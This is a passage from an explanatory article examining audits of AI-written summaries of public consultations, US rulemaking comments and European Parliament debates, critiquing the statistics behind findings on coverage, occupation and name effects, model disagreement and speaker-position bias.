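| Critical thinking over narrow technical training | 0.51 |
| A national AI literacy strategy | 0.38 |
| Job losses and mental dependence on AI | 0.45 |

Only the highest of the six scores counts, so the parent's score is 0.51, about average for education. Mahajan counted people as excluded if they scored below 0.39 on education or 0.42 on trust, so this parent counts as covered. But the ministry could write a sentence on each of these subjects without reporting that anyone wanted AI kept out of primary schools.

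### A baseline that reversed the result

To give the scores a baseline, Mahajan drew six responses at random in the April version, treated them as if they were the summary, and recomputed everyone's score. He did this 2,000 times per theme. The ministry's education summary averaged 0.514, which is 9.1% lower than the random responses' average of 0.565. Its trust summary averaged 0.533, which is 8.0% lower than the random average of 0.579. These percentages compare average similarity and do not measure the share of people the summaries missed.

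Mahajan reported that random draws would do as badly as the official summaries less than once in a thousand times. His other figures suggest the evidence is weaker than that. The averages from the random draws had a standard deviation (typical spread) of 0.024 for education and 0.022 for trust, so both official summaries were about 2.1 standard deviations below the middle. If the draws followed a bell curve, nearly 2% would fall that low.

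In the revised version, Mahajan used a different baseline, random text of exactly the same length as the summaries. This time the official summaries had higher average coverage than the baseline, but whether the difference was statistically significant depended on the embedding model.

The most likely reason for the reversal is length. The April baseline consisted of six whole responses, which could each run to several paragraphs and cover many subjects, while the ministry had six sentences. If the responses averaged 100 words and the sentences 25, the random "summary" would have had four times as much text to match against. Length mattered in Mahajan's own April data, where the shortest fifth of responses scored about 0.04 lower than otherwise similar ones, nearly as much as the official summaries' whole shortfall of about 0.05.

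The random responses also had an advantage in style, because their writers were answering the same questions as everyone else, often just as informally. A ministry's prose will look less like a typical response even when it reports that response correctly. Cutting the random text to the same length doesn't remove this advantage, so the official summaries did better despite it.

The claim that the government's summaries represented people worse than random quotations would have therefore no longer holds. The newer result is only weak evidence that the summaries were good, though, since any summary should at least do better than random text of the same length.

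Neither baseline can show whether AI caused the gaps. In April, Mahajan attributed them to "a structural property of neural summarization". But officials had reviewed and rewritten the models' output, and he compared the result with random text rather than with a summary people had written without AI.

### Why about 16% had to be excluded

In April, Mahajan counted 421 people excluded from the summaries on education (16.9%) and 422 on trust (15.3%). These figures are a poor measure of how badly the ministry did because they mostly follow from his cutoff, which was one standard deviation below the average score. In any set of scores shaped roughly like a bell curve, about 16% fall below that point, whether the summary is good or bad.

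Mahajan also tried other cutoffs, and his results stay fairly close to what a bell curve would give.

| Cutoff below the average | Bell curve | Education | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 standard deviations | 30.9% | 31.8% | 26.4% |
| 1 standard deviation | 15.9% | 16.9% | 15.3% |
| 2 standard deviations | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.6% |

Suppose the ministry had rewritten its summary of education so that every response scored 0.1 higher. The average would rise by 0.1, the cutoff would rise with it, and the same 421 people would still count as excluded. An official checking whether a second draft was better would have to keep the cutoff from the first.

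### Which groups scored lowest

The cutoff determines roughly how many people count as excluded, but not who they are. Mahajan grouped responses with similar embeddings, producing nine groups for education and seven for trust. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, then named each group based on the ten responses nearest its centre. The table gives the April figures for six of the 16 groups.

| Group | Theme | Responses | Excluded |
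|---|---|---|---|
| Distrust in technology and oversight | Trust | 193 | 88.1% |
| Critique of educational technology | Education | 173 | 78.6% |
| Opposition to AI in society | Education | 387 | 40.3% |
| Holistic education and community engagement | Education | 304 | 34.5% |
| Scepticism towards AI in education | Education | 304 | 0.7% |
| Workforce skills for the digital economy | Education | 335 | 0.0% |

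The exclusions are heavily concentrated in a few groups. On education, the three groups with the lowest coverage account for about a third of the responses but 94% of the excluded people. On trust, the distrustful group accounts for 7% of the responses but 40% of the exclusions. The revision used a different baseline, and Mahajan again found the lowest coverage around criticism of educational technology and distrust of technology and oversight.

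Some concentration was inevitable. Each group is a region in the embedding space and each of the summary's six sentences is a point, so any six sentences will be far from some groups. Several of the distant groups contain people who reject AI or doubt the reasons for promoting it, which is more telling than the concentration itself.

The table only partly supports Mahajan's conclusion that the summaries exclude dissent. Sceptics of AI in education were almost fully covered, with about two of 304 below the cutoff, while supporters of holistic education, who aren't obviously dissenters, were poorly covered. It might be more accurate to say that the summaries were far from the responses of people who didn't accept the question. The ministry asked how to build trust in AI. A sceptic who answers that schools need to teach more critical thinking can still fit a sentence about skills, but someone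 who answers "I don't trust the companies, and I don't trust you to regulate them" has rejected the question's premise. Even the ministry's sentence about strong scepticism and demands for strict regulation describes people who think regulation could work.

The distrustful group could also score low because, for example, its members wrote very short or unusual answers that would be far from almost any text. Computing the same rates for random text of equal length would help to test this. If the group scored just as low against random text, the ministry's choice of content would be a less likely cause.

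The results for groups are more reliable than those for individuals. Mahajan repeated the analysis with two other embedding models, and the same groups did worst each time. Those models agreed with the first on whether a person was excluded in 86 to 91% of cases, but agreement is easy because most people are not excluded under any model. If each model excludes about 16%, then roughly 30 to 40% of the people excluded by one model would count as covered under another. The software Mahajan released with the audit includes a page where citizens can check whether a summary represented their submission, and the answer they get could depend on the choice of model.

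Of the 2,392 people who answered on both themes, 154 scored below both cutoffs, about three times as many as chance would produce. Mahajan suggests that such people are nearly invisible to AI summarisation because of how they write, which includes being direct rather than tentative. But in his own estimates, assertive responses scored slightly higher than comparable ones. A simpler explanation is that people who distrust AI are likely to say so on both themes.

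### High scores for misreported views

Opposite statements can have similar embeddings, as with the invented submissions on a licence, so a summary can score highly while reporting the wrong side. If another parent had written "Bring AI into primary schools", the score might have been close to the first parent's 0.51. The 0.7% exclusion rate for sceptics of AI in education shows that the summaries represented their view only if the summary sentences closest to their submissions express scepticism.

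In a separate check, Mahajan used GPT-4o-mini to compare the stance of each summary sentence with that of the ten responses closest to it. On education, the model classified four of the six sentences as toning down what people had written, one as matching it and one as reversing it. In the sentence classified as a reversal, the ministry wrote that people emphasised critical thinking "over narrow technical training", while the nearest respondents wanted critical thinking and the humanities to replace training in AI. That looks more like softening than a reversal. On trust, the model's classifications varied so much between runs that Mahajan left them out of his main analysis.

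Low scores can also be misleading. In Mahajan's example, a respondent writes "AI will destroy the teaching profession" and the summary mentions "concerns about job displacement". The two texts are only moderately similar, but the summary still includes the respondent's concern in a milder form. Mahajan therefore treats a low score as a reason to investigate rather than proof of exclusion.

Mahajan also counted key phrases. About 77% of the education summary's phrases appeared in the responses, but only 13% of the responses' phrases appeared in the summary. He calls this gap "inconsistent with good-faith compression", but that doesn't follow, because software had extracted 2,272 phrases from the responses and only 30 from the summary. Even an honest six-sentence summary that added almost nothing of its own would omit most of what people wrote.

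### Coverage without proportion

Suppose 90 people want an AI law, ten do not, and a summary has one sentence for each side. Everyone's view closely matches a sentence in the summary, so coverage is excellent, but a reader could think opinion is evenly split. BetaKit's *We ran the numbers on Canada’s AI consultation* tried to supply the figures missing from the ministry's summary by counting keywords, and found words about economic benefits in 35.6% of entries and words about harms in 34.6%. This suggests that the public has two large concerns, although a keyword count can't distinguish people who fear a harm from people who think others exaggerate it.

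Mahajan's second measure, the **Wasserstein distance**, does take proportions into account. It treats the responses as earth spread over a landscape and the summary sentences as holes of equal size, and finds the cheapest way to move all the earth into the holes:

*W*² = min Σ *mᵢⱼ* × *dᵢⱼ*²

Here *mᵢⱼ* is the share of earth that moves from response *i* to sentence *j*, and *dᵢⱼ* is the distance between them. In the example of the AI law, each of the two sentences must take half the earth, so the earth from 40 of the 90 supporters has to move to the opponents' sentence. If the two positions are a distance *d* apart, *W*² is 0.4*d*², and *W* is about 0.63*d*. A summary with nine sentences in favour and one against would score zero, the best possible score.

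The measure doesn't account for proportions that a writer gives as numbers. A summary that says "Ninety people supported a law. Ten opposed it." reports the split exactly, but the measure would penalise it for giving each side one sentence.

On this measure, too, the official summaries did worse than the average random draw in April. But the gap on trust was smaller than the usual variation between draws, and the random draws again consisted of whole responses.

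### Better coverage in the same space

An **extractive summary** consists of passages copied from the submissions, while the ministry's summaries were mostly new prose. In April, Mahajan built an extractive benchmark by repeatedly adding whichever response most reduced the Wasserstein distance. The benchmark's distance was 0.594 on education, compared with 0.706 for the official summary, and 0.580 on trust, compared with 0.684. The comparison favored the benchmark because it could use whole responses of any length and he tested it on the same people whose responses he had used to build it.

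His revision corrects both problems. He limited the copied text to the length of the official summary and used **cross-fitting**, which means choosing passages from one part of the submissions, testing them on another part, and then swapping the parts. The extractive benchmarks still covered people better than the official summaries did, both on average and among those with the lowest scores, so the ministry's limited space cannot fully explain the gaps.

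The benchmarks had one advantage over the ministry's summaries, because a computer chose their passages for coverage, while the officials were trying to write readable paragraphs. A set of copied passages may not make sense as a report, and readers would have to guess how many people hold the view in each one. But copying helps with attribution, since quoting a sentence in full doesn't soften it. A ministry could keep its own prose and add a few quotations from the groups it covers worst.

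Officials could also use the coverage score while drafting. Mahajan's software displays the responses with low scores so that a writer can revise the summary and measure it again. But writers might then aim for the score. Adding "Participants also discussed trust in technology and its oversight" would probably bring many of the 193 distrustful responses closer to the summary, but readers would still not learn that any of those people were distrustful.

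## US rulemaking comments summarised under different names and by different models

The audit of Canada's summaries showed which views were far from the ministry's sentences, but it could not show why. In two studies of comments on US regulations, researchers tested possible causes by keeping the comments the same and changing either who seemed to have written them or which model processed them.

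### The duty to answer

A US federal agency that wants to make or repeal a regulation usually has to publish a proposal, invite public comments, and explain its final decision. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 sets the basic rules for this process, called notice-and-comment rulemaking. One letter with a new argument may count for more than ten thousand copies of a form letter, because comments are not votes. But the agency must respond to every significant comment, and a court can strike down the rule if it doesn't. The officials who collected comments on AI accountability in 2023 had no such duty, because they were preparing a report rather than a regulation.

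This duty makes omission an especially serious error, because officials cannot answer an objection they never see. They can still answer objections if they only misjudge how many people oppose the rule.

Cary Coglianese, who studies regulation at the University of Pennsylvania, recalls in Government Executive's *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (2026) that agencies' contractors used to photocopy comments, cut them up and sort the pieces by topic. Several agencies now use or are developing software for this work. *All Public Voices Are Equal, But Are Some More Equal Than Others* (Kim, Janssen and colleagues, 2026) describes the tools at the Departments of the Interior, Justice and Energy. *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (Lee, 2026) covers the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Department of Transportation,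 and the National Law Review lists the tool at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA).

| Agency | What the software does |
|---|---|
| Interior | Classifies and organises comments |
| Justice | Detects duplicates and machine-written comments, groups the rest by topic and picks out substantive arguments |
| Energy | Extracts points from comments on environmental reviews |
| CDC | Judges whether each commenter supports, opposes or is neutral about a rule |
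| Transportation | Sorts comments and detects their sentiment |
| EPA | Picks out "substantive material" (not yet in use when the agency listed it) |

Other uses are harder to establish. Skerry (2026) reports in *Don't Believe the Hype* that a legal group sued the Education Department in October 2025. The legal group suspected that the department had used AI to review and answer comments, and wanted it to disclose how much. Skerry wrote the memo for Public Citizen, a campaign group that opposes AI in rulemaking.

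Such a tool is hard to check, because the surest way to find out whether a summary has missed an argument is to read all the comments. *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026), an essay in a Harvard law journal, suggests that agencies try their models on past rulemakings and compare the results with what their staff wrote at the time. It also suggests asking a model the same question several times, since consistent answers give "greater confidence".

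Officials could also misuse a model on purpose. At the event that Government Executive covered, Jonathan Walter of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a coalition of civil rights groups, warned that officials could tell a model to ignore every comment that mentions race. Kim and colleagues tested whether models treat commenters differently without being told to.

### The same comment from a street vendor and a financial analyst

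Kim and colleagues collected 9,438 comments on two proposals, one about environmental reviews and the other about repealing limits on greenhouse gases from power plants. They removed duplicates and very short comments and drew a sample of 182. They then deleted everything that identified the commenters and checked the results by hand.

Next, the researchers gave each comment invented authors. A typical version began with "My name is Mary Miller, and I am a street vendor", continued with the unchanged comment, and ended with her signature. They used 16 names, two for each combination of gender and four racial groups. Each name appeared once as a street vendor and once as a financial analyst, which made 32 versions, and a 33rd had no author. The researchers chose these occupations because the two differ greatly in prestige but have no obvious connection to environmental rules, whereas a doctor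 or lawyer might have seemed to have relevant expertise.

Eight models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta then received each version with the request "Summarize this public comment". They produced over 106,000 summaries, including those from further runs to test the effect of spelling errors. Researchers call this a counterfactual design, because it shows what the model would have written if somebody else had sent the same comment. The argument never changes, so any consistent difference between the summaries must come from the stated identity.

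Kim and colleagues measured how much meaning a summary kept by computing the cosine similarity between its embedding and that of the original comment. They also measured the summary's tone, length and reading level. The table gives the average difference between summaries for the street vendor and those for the financial analyst.

| Measure | Difference for the street vendor | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
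| Similarity to the comment | 0.010 lower | The average was 0.77, with a standard deviation of 0.12 |
| Reading level | 0.7 school grades lower | The average was about grade 18 |
| Tone, from −1 to 1 | 0.03 more positive | Repeated runs gave less stable results than for the other measures |
| Length, as a share of the comment | 0.3 percentage points lower | About a word and a half for a 500-word comment |

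The difference in similarity between the occupations is almost certainly not due to chance, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.009 to 0.011. It appeared in all eight models, in the comments on both proposals and with three different prompts. But it is very small, less than a tenth of the usual variation between summaries. With more than 46,000 summaries, even a tiny difference will be statistically significant. One extra point for writing quality on a five-point scale was associated with an increase in similarity of 0.094, about nine times the difference between the occupations.

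### Is the meaning lost, or is the speaker mentioned?

Part of the difference may come from the summaries mentioning the author's job. In an example Kim and colleagues give from the middle of the range, a comment defends pollution limits on Christian grounds. The model attributed the argument to "an Evangelical Christian perspective" when it was given no author, and to Blanca Rodriguez, "an Evangelical Christian and street vendor", when it was given one. The two summaries present much the same argument, but the second adds a name and a job that were not in the original comment, which can lower its similarity score.

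A financial analyst's summary can also mention a name and a job, so much of this effect should cancel out when the two are compared. But the effect of the job titles themselves doesn't cancel, because an embedding model may well place "financial analyst" closer than "street vendor" to a text about the costs of regulation. Kim and colleagues suggest that the summarising models may have learned from texts in which financial analysts discuss regulation more often than street vendors do. The embedding model that scored the summaries could have learned the same association.

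The reading level shows how much two words can matter. The standard Flesch-Kincaid formula is

grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59.

"Financial analyst" has three more syllables than "street vendor". If a 100-word summary mentions the job once, replacing the first with the second lowers the grade by 11.8 × 3/100, or about 0.35, even if the model describes the argument in the same words. That is half of the reported gap of 0.7. In a 50-word summary, the replacement would account for the whole gap.

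Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their similarity score measures overlap in topic rather than logical faithfulness, and that no human judged whether the summaries preserved the arguments. But they describe no step that removed names and jobs from the summaries before scoring. They could still test whether these details explain the gap in scores by replacing every name and job in the existing summaries with "the commenter" and rescoring them. If the gap remained, it would be much stronger evidence that the models had described the argument itself differently.

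Mentioning the commenter's job isn't a mistake in an attributed summary. If a street vendor comments on a rule about street trading, officials need to know that the comment came from a street vendor. The more informative summary could therefore get a lower score.

The study's most extreme example is also weak evidence that a commenter's occupation affects the summary. Kim and colleagues report that one model summarised a comment in detail when it had no author, but when it came from "Mary Miller, a street vendor", the model wrote that "No further substantive feedback was provided". The comment's text was a page from the *Federal Register*, the government's official journal, announcing a draft study of a chemical. If Mary Miller had sent in that page, it would be fair to say that she had offered no feedback of her own. The researchers also don't show what the model wrote when a financial analyst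 sent the same page, so readers can't compare the two occupations.

### Names, spelling and suppliers

The results for race were inconsistent. Race had a statistically significant effect on tone and length but not on similarity or reading level, and a second statistical method favoured no effect on any of the four. The results also depended heavily on which names the researchers used. Testing only "Hung Nguyen" would have led to a different conclusion from testing only "Thuy Kim". Kim and colleagues think the models were reacting to particular words, such as "Washington", which is also a place, rather than to race.

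That may be right, but the study can't rule out an effect of race. Summaries under Asian-associated names were on average 0.015 less similar to the comment than those under White-associated names, a larger gap than the one between occupations. With only four names in each group, the researchers could not tell whether race or the particular names caused the difference.

The same doubt applies to occupation, because they used only one job title at each level of prestige. They stress that the occupation result changed by 0% when they accounted for individual names, but the design guaranteed this, because every name appeared equally often with both jobs. Without other job titles, they could not tell whether the models would treat a plumber or a cleaner like the street vendor, or whether the models and the scoring simply react to the words "street vendor".

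Gender had no effect in the main analysis. An appendix reports a small difference in reading level when the models had to stay under 100 words, but that test covered only 25 comments.

Spelling and grammar mistakes hardly affected the summaries. Kim and colleagues added about two errors per 100 words to the 94 less well-written comments, including misspellings, missing articles and wrong verb forms. Similarity, tone and reading level did not change significantly, and the change in length was negligible. This is good news for people who write in a hurry or in a second language, although the error rate was only about half that of native speakers. How well a commenter argued was much more strongly associated with differences in the summaries, but this is only a correlation because the experiment did not vary argument quality.

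The gap between occupations was about 1.3% for Anthropic's models and 0.9% for Google's. Kim and colleagues conclude that an agency that chooses a supplier also chooses a level of fairness, which FedRAMP, the government's security certification for cloud services, does not cover. But this difference between suppliers is tiny, and a larger one favours Anthropic. Adding any author lowered the similarity by 0.08 on average for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash but hardly changed it for Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus. An agency that compared only the gaps between occupations could therefore pick a model whose summaries change more when a comment has a name on it.

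The study does not compare the models with human summarisers. Staff who read comments can also be influenced by a name or a job. In similar experiments on hiring, employers called back White-named applicants 36% more often than equally qualified Black-named ones, according to an estimate that Kim and colleagues cite. Hiring is too different from summarising for a direct comparison, but this finding makes it unsafe to assume that human summarisers would have treated the street vendor and the analyst alike.

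### Four models read comments about food shops

An agency's choice of model can also affect which arguments its staff see. In *When Models Disagree*, Najera, Moon and colleagues (2026) studied 1,260 comments on a 2016 US Department of Agriculture proposal that would have required shops that accept food stamps to stock a wider range of staple foods. Health workers tended to welcome better access to healthy food, while shopkeepers worried about costs, shelf space and spoiled produce.

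The researchers used GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Llama 3.3 and Mistral Medium. They asked each model whether the commenter supported the rule and what the main argument was, in one or two words. They also worded the request in five ways, for example with headings or an instruction to act as a senior policy analyst.

All four models were good at telling support from opposition, matching a human's labels on 150 comments 93 to 96% of the time, whatever the wording. But they divided the arguments up very differently. GPT-5.4 produced an average of 237 themes, and Mistral produced 137.

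To compare two lists of themes, Najera and colleagues used **Jaccard similarity**, the number of themes on both lists divided by the number on at least one:

*J*(*A*, *B*) = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|

The average overlap between two lists of themes was 0.13 when the same model answered two versions of the request, and 0.03 when two different models answered. For lists of 200 themes each, 0.13 would mean about 46 shared themes and 0.03 about 12. The choice of model therefore changed the themes more than the wording of the request did.

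These figures exaggerate the differences in meaning, because the measure counts "food access" and "healthy food access" as unrelated. The researchers also grouped labels with similar embeddings, and the models' labels still often fell into different groups. But some of those differences look minor. For example, the researchers counted deep disagreement on one comment that all four models classed as opposed, where the labels included "Reduced Access", "Access Exception", "Access" and "Food Access". These differences could still matter to the agency, because if the commenter was asking for an exception to the rule, only "Access Exception" would show officials that they had a request to answer.

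Najera and colleagues then gave the models 17 fixed categories that nutrition researchers had developed from the same comments. The table compares the four models' most frequent labels.

| Labels from the four models | Free choice of theme | 17 fixed categories |
|---|---|---|
| All the same | 1.4% | 29.9% |
| Two different themes | 13.9% | 49.0% |
| Three or four different themes | 78.3% | 12.4% |
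| Disagreement on support or opposition | 6.3% | 8.7% |

The models agreed with each other more often when they used fixed categories, but mainly because they had fewer labels to choose from. With only one category, they would have agreed every time. Najera and colleagues say the categories suppressed the disagreement rather than resolving it.

With the fixed categories, the models still identified the commenter's side correctly in 91 to 93% of cases, but Gemini chose the same theme as the human in only 70% of cases and Mistral in only 41%. Some of these mismatches are reasonable, since the categories overlap ("nutrition", "health" and the relationship between the two are separate categories) and a comment with several arguments could have only one label. But an agency has to answer commenters' reasons, and a tool like the CDC's, which sorts commenters into supporters, opponents and neutrals,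 could score very well on accuracy without identifying a single argument.

### When the models saw one another's labels

Najera and colleagues next chose 40 comments, ten from each row of the table above. The four models and one human annotator labelled them independently. In a second round, each model saw all four models' first labels and could revise its own. The annotator saw the models' labels from both rounds, with supporting quotations, and could also revise their own labels.

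| Labeller | Kept the same theme | Moved to another labeller's theme | Chose a new theme |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 31 | 9 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 31 | 9 | 0 |
| Mistral Medium | 23 | 11 | 6 |
| Llama 3.3 | 23 | 5 | 12 |
| Human annotator | 19 | 12 | 9 |

The human revised most often, and nine of the 21 revisions introduced a theme that no model had proposed in the first round. Discussion between models does not always lead to agreement. For a short comment about "food deserts" (areas with few places to buy fresh food), seeing the other labels increased the number of different themes from two to four.

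A revision wasn't necessarily an improvement. A trainee dietitian supported the rule because many families could not eat well "due to financial limitations and lack of access to healthy foods". The annotator first wrote that the proposal would improve the health of "less-affluent people", then, influenced by a quotation that one of the models had selected, broadened this to "population health outcomes". The first label seems closer to what the dietitian wrote, since the second strengthens the claim.

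The study did not measure the quality of the labels, and it had only one annotator. It also had no group that labelled the comments a second time without seeing anyone else's labels. The models ran at a temperature that lets their answers vary, so some models might have changed their labels anyway.

### Which comments should a person read?

Najera and colleagues recommend using disagreement between models to choose which comments staff should read. With the fixed categories, the models disagreed about the commenter's side on 110 comments and chose three or four different themes on another 156. Staff who read only those 266 would cover about a fifth of the collection, including many of the comments hardest to reduce to one label. The researchers also want officials to see each model's label instead of a single merged answer, so they can notice an alternative reading and challenge the one they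 were given.

The method cannot flag a comment that all the models misread in the same way. The human annotator's instructions included this warning: "Many model-converged concepts are still wrong or partial." The four models agreed on 377 comments under the fixed categories, so a reviewer who read only the comments they disagreed on would skip all 377.

The fixed categories could produce such errors. Each category belonged to one side, and the models were instructed to take the commenter's stance from the category. If a supporter of the rule mainly asked for clearer definitions, every model that followed the instructions would choose "Rule Ambiguity", an opponents' category, and record the supporter as an opponent. Because the models shared these instructions, agreement between them would not reveal the fault, as with the worldview labels for the AI Action Plan comments.

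Checking a random sample of the comments on which the models agree would help an agency find wrong labels. If one in ten of those labels were wrong, the chance of finding no errors in a sample of 50 would be about 0.9⁵⁰, or 0.5%. But even a careful reader might not notice a small bias, such as the one Kim and colleagues may have found. Comparing their eight models with one another would not have revealed it either, because all eight moved in the same direction. To detect such a bias, an agency would have to give the models the same comment under different names, as Kim and colleagues did.

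## European Parliament debates and who gets credited with what

Parliamentary debates are the clearest test of misattribution. A summary of a debate has to identify who argued what, whereas a government can summarise thousands of comments without naming anyone. If the summary credits one member's argument to another, anyone with the transcript can show the mistake.

European Parliament debates are especially hard to summarise because members speak in 24 official languages. In *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025) had five language models, including Claude, Gemma 3 and Phi-4, summarise 50 debates from 2005 and 2006, containing 1,242 speeches. Each model summarised every debate using four methods, from both the original multilingual transcripts and the official English translations, which produced 2,000 summaries.

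The researchers have a practical stake in the results because Cross and his partners are building ParliView, a chat service to answer the public's questions about what members have said (Insight Centre, *Using AI to build political transparency*, 2025). One of the partners, the campaign group Transparency International EU, announced an event to present it in October 2026 (Engelbrecht-Bogdanov, *Accountable AI for a transparent European Parliament?*, 2026).

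### Rebuilding each speech from the summary

Suppose members debate two proposals, a ban on live facial recognition in public places and a public register of the AI systems police use. An invented member, Mr Costa, says, "Small police forces cannot afford the extra work of a register. I will vote against it unless the Union pays." In the study, a model breaks each speech into four main parts, which the researchers took from political scientists' work on how legislators bargain.

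| Part | Costa's speech |
|---|---|
| Issue | The cost of the register to small police forces |
| Position | Against the register, unless the EU pays |
| Argument | Small forces cannot afford the extra work |
| Proposal | EU money for the register |

A model then fills in the same template for Costa, using only what the finished debate summary credits to him. Software compares the two versions. If the summary gives Costa's argument to his colleague Ms Berg, the argument is missing from his rebuilt speech and appears in hers, so both score worse. Comparing the whole summary with the whole transcript could miss this error, because the argument is still in the summary.

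The comparison uses BERTScore, which matches each word in one text with the word closest in meaning in the other. **Precision** is high if what the summary credits to Costa resembles what he said. **Recall** is high if most of what he said appears in the summary under his name. A combined score, F1, is high only if both are:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If a summary accurately reports one of Costa's four points, its precision for him might be 0.9 and its recall 0.25, for an F1 of about 0.39.

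Like the cosine similarity of embeddings, BERTScore can miss a reversed position, so this test is probably better at finding swapped speakers.

### Speakers in the middle

The simplest method is **flat summarisation**, in which a model receives the whole transcript and writes the summary in one go. Another version tested added the instruction to "give equal attention to all speakers".

**Hierarchical summarisation** divides the work into steps. In the one-level method, a model fills in the template for each speech separately, then writes the debate summary from the completed templates. In the two-level method, the model uses the completed templates to write separate summaries of all the positions, issues, arguments and proposals, then combines these four summaries into one.

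With flat summarisation, every model under-represented speakers in the middle of the debate. The first version of the study, posted in July 2025, has the most detailed figures. It tested four models on different debates, whose speakers included members of Identity and Democracy, a nationalist group founded in 2019. Cunningham and colleagues fitted a curve to each model's scores, with *x* running from 0 for the start of the debate to 1 for the end. For Phi-4, the curve was:

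log(F1 / (1 − F1)) = −1.763 − 3.521*x* + 4.523*x*²

At *x* = 0.5, the right side is about −2.39, which corresponds to an F1 of 0.08. The table gives the same calculation for all four models. The scores are useful only for comparison, because a score of 0.3 does not mean that the summary kept 30% of a speech.

| Model | Flat: first, middle, last speaker | Hierarchical: first, middle, last speaker |
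|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.33, 0.21, 0.23 | 0.26, 0.20, 0.19 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.25, 0.20, 0.19 | 0.26, 0.27, 0.24 |
| Mistral | 0.12, 0.08, 0.22 | 0.13, 0.14, 0.14 |
| Phi-4 | 0.15, 0.08, 0.32 | 0.12, 0.13, 0.12 |

The two larger models favoured early speakers, while Mistral and Phi-4 favoured late ones and ignored many of those in the middle entirely.

The result is harder to interpret because speaking order isn't random. Debates in the European Parliament usually open with the member responsible for the report and the main speakers for each political group, and ordinary members follow. A good human summariser might also give less space to the middle of a debate. But importance can't explain the whole pattern, because then all four models should have favoured the same speakers, and they didn't. The position of a speech in the transcript must explain at least part of the difference.

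Hierarchical summarisation treated speakers more equally, but not always by helping those who had been at a disadvantage. With GPT-4.1, the middle and last speakers gained and nobody lost. With Claude, the gap shrank because the first speakers lost much of their advantage, while the middle speakers stayed about the same. With Phi-4, the middle speakers gained a little and the last speakers lost a lot. Average scores rose for Mistral, from 0.072 to 0.142, and for Phi-4, from 0.096 to 0.132, but fell slightly for Claude.

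Asking for equal attention had no effect on the two smaller models. It gave both larger models their best average scores, 0.258 for Claude and 0.313 for GPT-4.1, but Claude's gains went mainly to the early speakers. An official who mainly wants to preserve as much of each speech as possible might therefore prefer a flat summary with this instruction, at least from a larger model, while one who cares most about equal treatment would choose the hierarchical method.

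The test may also favor the hierarchical method, because the completed templates are both the source for its summaries and the standard for scoring them. If the model that filled in Costa's template left out "unless the EU pays", the hierarchical summary would leave it out too, and its score would not fall. A flat summary that kept the condition would get no credit for it. But the researchers had people check 30 of the extractions, which were 96% accurate, so such errors are probably too rare to explain the smaller models' large gains.

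### Language and party

The summaries represented English speakers more faithfully than speakers of languages with less training text, whichever method the models used. These differences were smaller than those from speaking order. They remained when the models worked from the official English translations, so a model's poor performance in Lithuanian, for example, can't fully explain them. Translated speeches may be harder to summarise, or members from different countries may talk about different things.

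Models translate from some of the Parliament's languages much better than from others. Lerner and Yvon (2025), in *Assessing the Political Fairness of Multilingual LLMs*, had five models translate 23,386 sentences from 2011 debates in all 420 combinations of 21 languages. They ranked the source languages by translation quality from 0 (worst) to 19 (best). English averaged 18.9 with every model, while Lithuanian never averaged more than 1.2. A service that translates speeches before summarising them would be working from translations of uneven quality.

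Cunningham and colleagues found that most models represented left-of-centre speakers more completely than others, after accounting for when they spoke. The pattern was clearest in Claude's summaries. In the smaller models it appeared only with the hierarchical methods, because their flat summaries left out too many speakers from every party to show a difference.

Lerner and Yvon found a different political pattern in translation. They gave the best-translated of eight party groups 7 points and the worst 0 for each pair of languages, so equal treatment would average 3.5. With the largest model, Llama 3.1 70B, and one of their two quality measures, the scores were:

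| Party group | Average points |
|---|---|
| European People's Party (centre-right) | 5.81 |
| Socialists and Democrats (centre-left) | 5.47 |
| Liberals | 5.16 |
| Members without a group | 2.40 |
| Greens | 1.06 |
| European United Left (far left) | 0.34 |

The far-left group ranked last or next to last with every model on both measures. Yet in the July 2025 version of the summary study, Claude and Phi-4 represented its successor, The Left, more faithfully than any other group. The two studies used different models and debates, but together they are evidence against the idea that models favour the left at every task.

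Neither result shows that the models react to party labels. Kim and colleagues could isolate the effect of a name by keeping each written comment the same, but members of different parties give different speeches. A speech with one concrete demand may be easier to summarise than one with many scattered complaints, and Lerner and Yvon found that topic affected translation quality separately from party. Rankings also exaggerate small gaps. In translations into English by the 70B model, the Socialists scored 41.6 out of 100 and the far left 39.8. Software produced all these scores, and Lerner and Yvon want human judges to confirm the results before anyone acts on them.

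### Left out or misreported?

A speaker can get a low F1 because the summary left them out or because it credited them with something they didn't say. Cunningham and colleagues use recall and precision to distinguish these causes, but they don't report what share of speakers each affected. Left-of-centre speakers had better recall, so the researchers conclude that the party difference comes mainly from who gets left out.

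The evidence that other parties were not also misreported more often is weaker, because a speaker missing from a summary gets a recall of 0 but a perfect precision of 1, since the summary made no false claim about them. Suppose a summary mentions all ten members of one party, with a precision of 0.6 each, but only five of another party's ten members, with a precision of 0.4 each. The second party's average precision is (5 × 1 + 5 × 0.4) / 10 = 0.7, which is higher than the first party's 0.6 even though the summary was less accurate about the members it mentioned. Calculating precision only for speakers who appear in the summary would remove this problem.

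*DIAL-SUMMER* (Ramnath, Chitsazan and colleagues, 2026) counted the two kinds of error separately in a simpler setting. Trained annotators checked Llama 3.3's summaries of 192 conversations between a person and a chatbot. In 29.7% of the summaries, at least one turn was missing, most often from the middle of the conversation. About 24% either put turns in the wrong order or credited words to the wrong speaker. In 20.8%, something a speaker had said was presented as plain fact, which in a debate would turn a politician's claim into the summary's own.

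These conversations had two speakers and at most 20 turns, while the debates from 2005 and 2006 averaged about 25 speeches, so the rates could be quite different for a parliament. Still, these rates suggest that misattribution can be a common error even when there are only two speakers.

### True sentences, wrong proposal

A summary can also name the right speaker and still attach the argument to the wrong proposal. In the invented debate, Ms Berg supports the ban on facial recognition, Ms Duval supports the register, and Costa opposes the register. A model might write:

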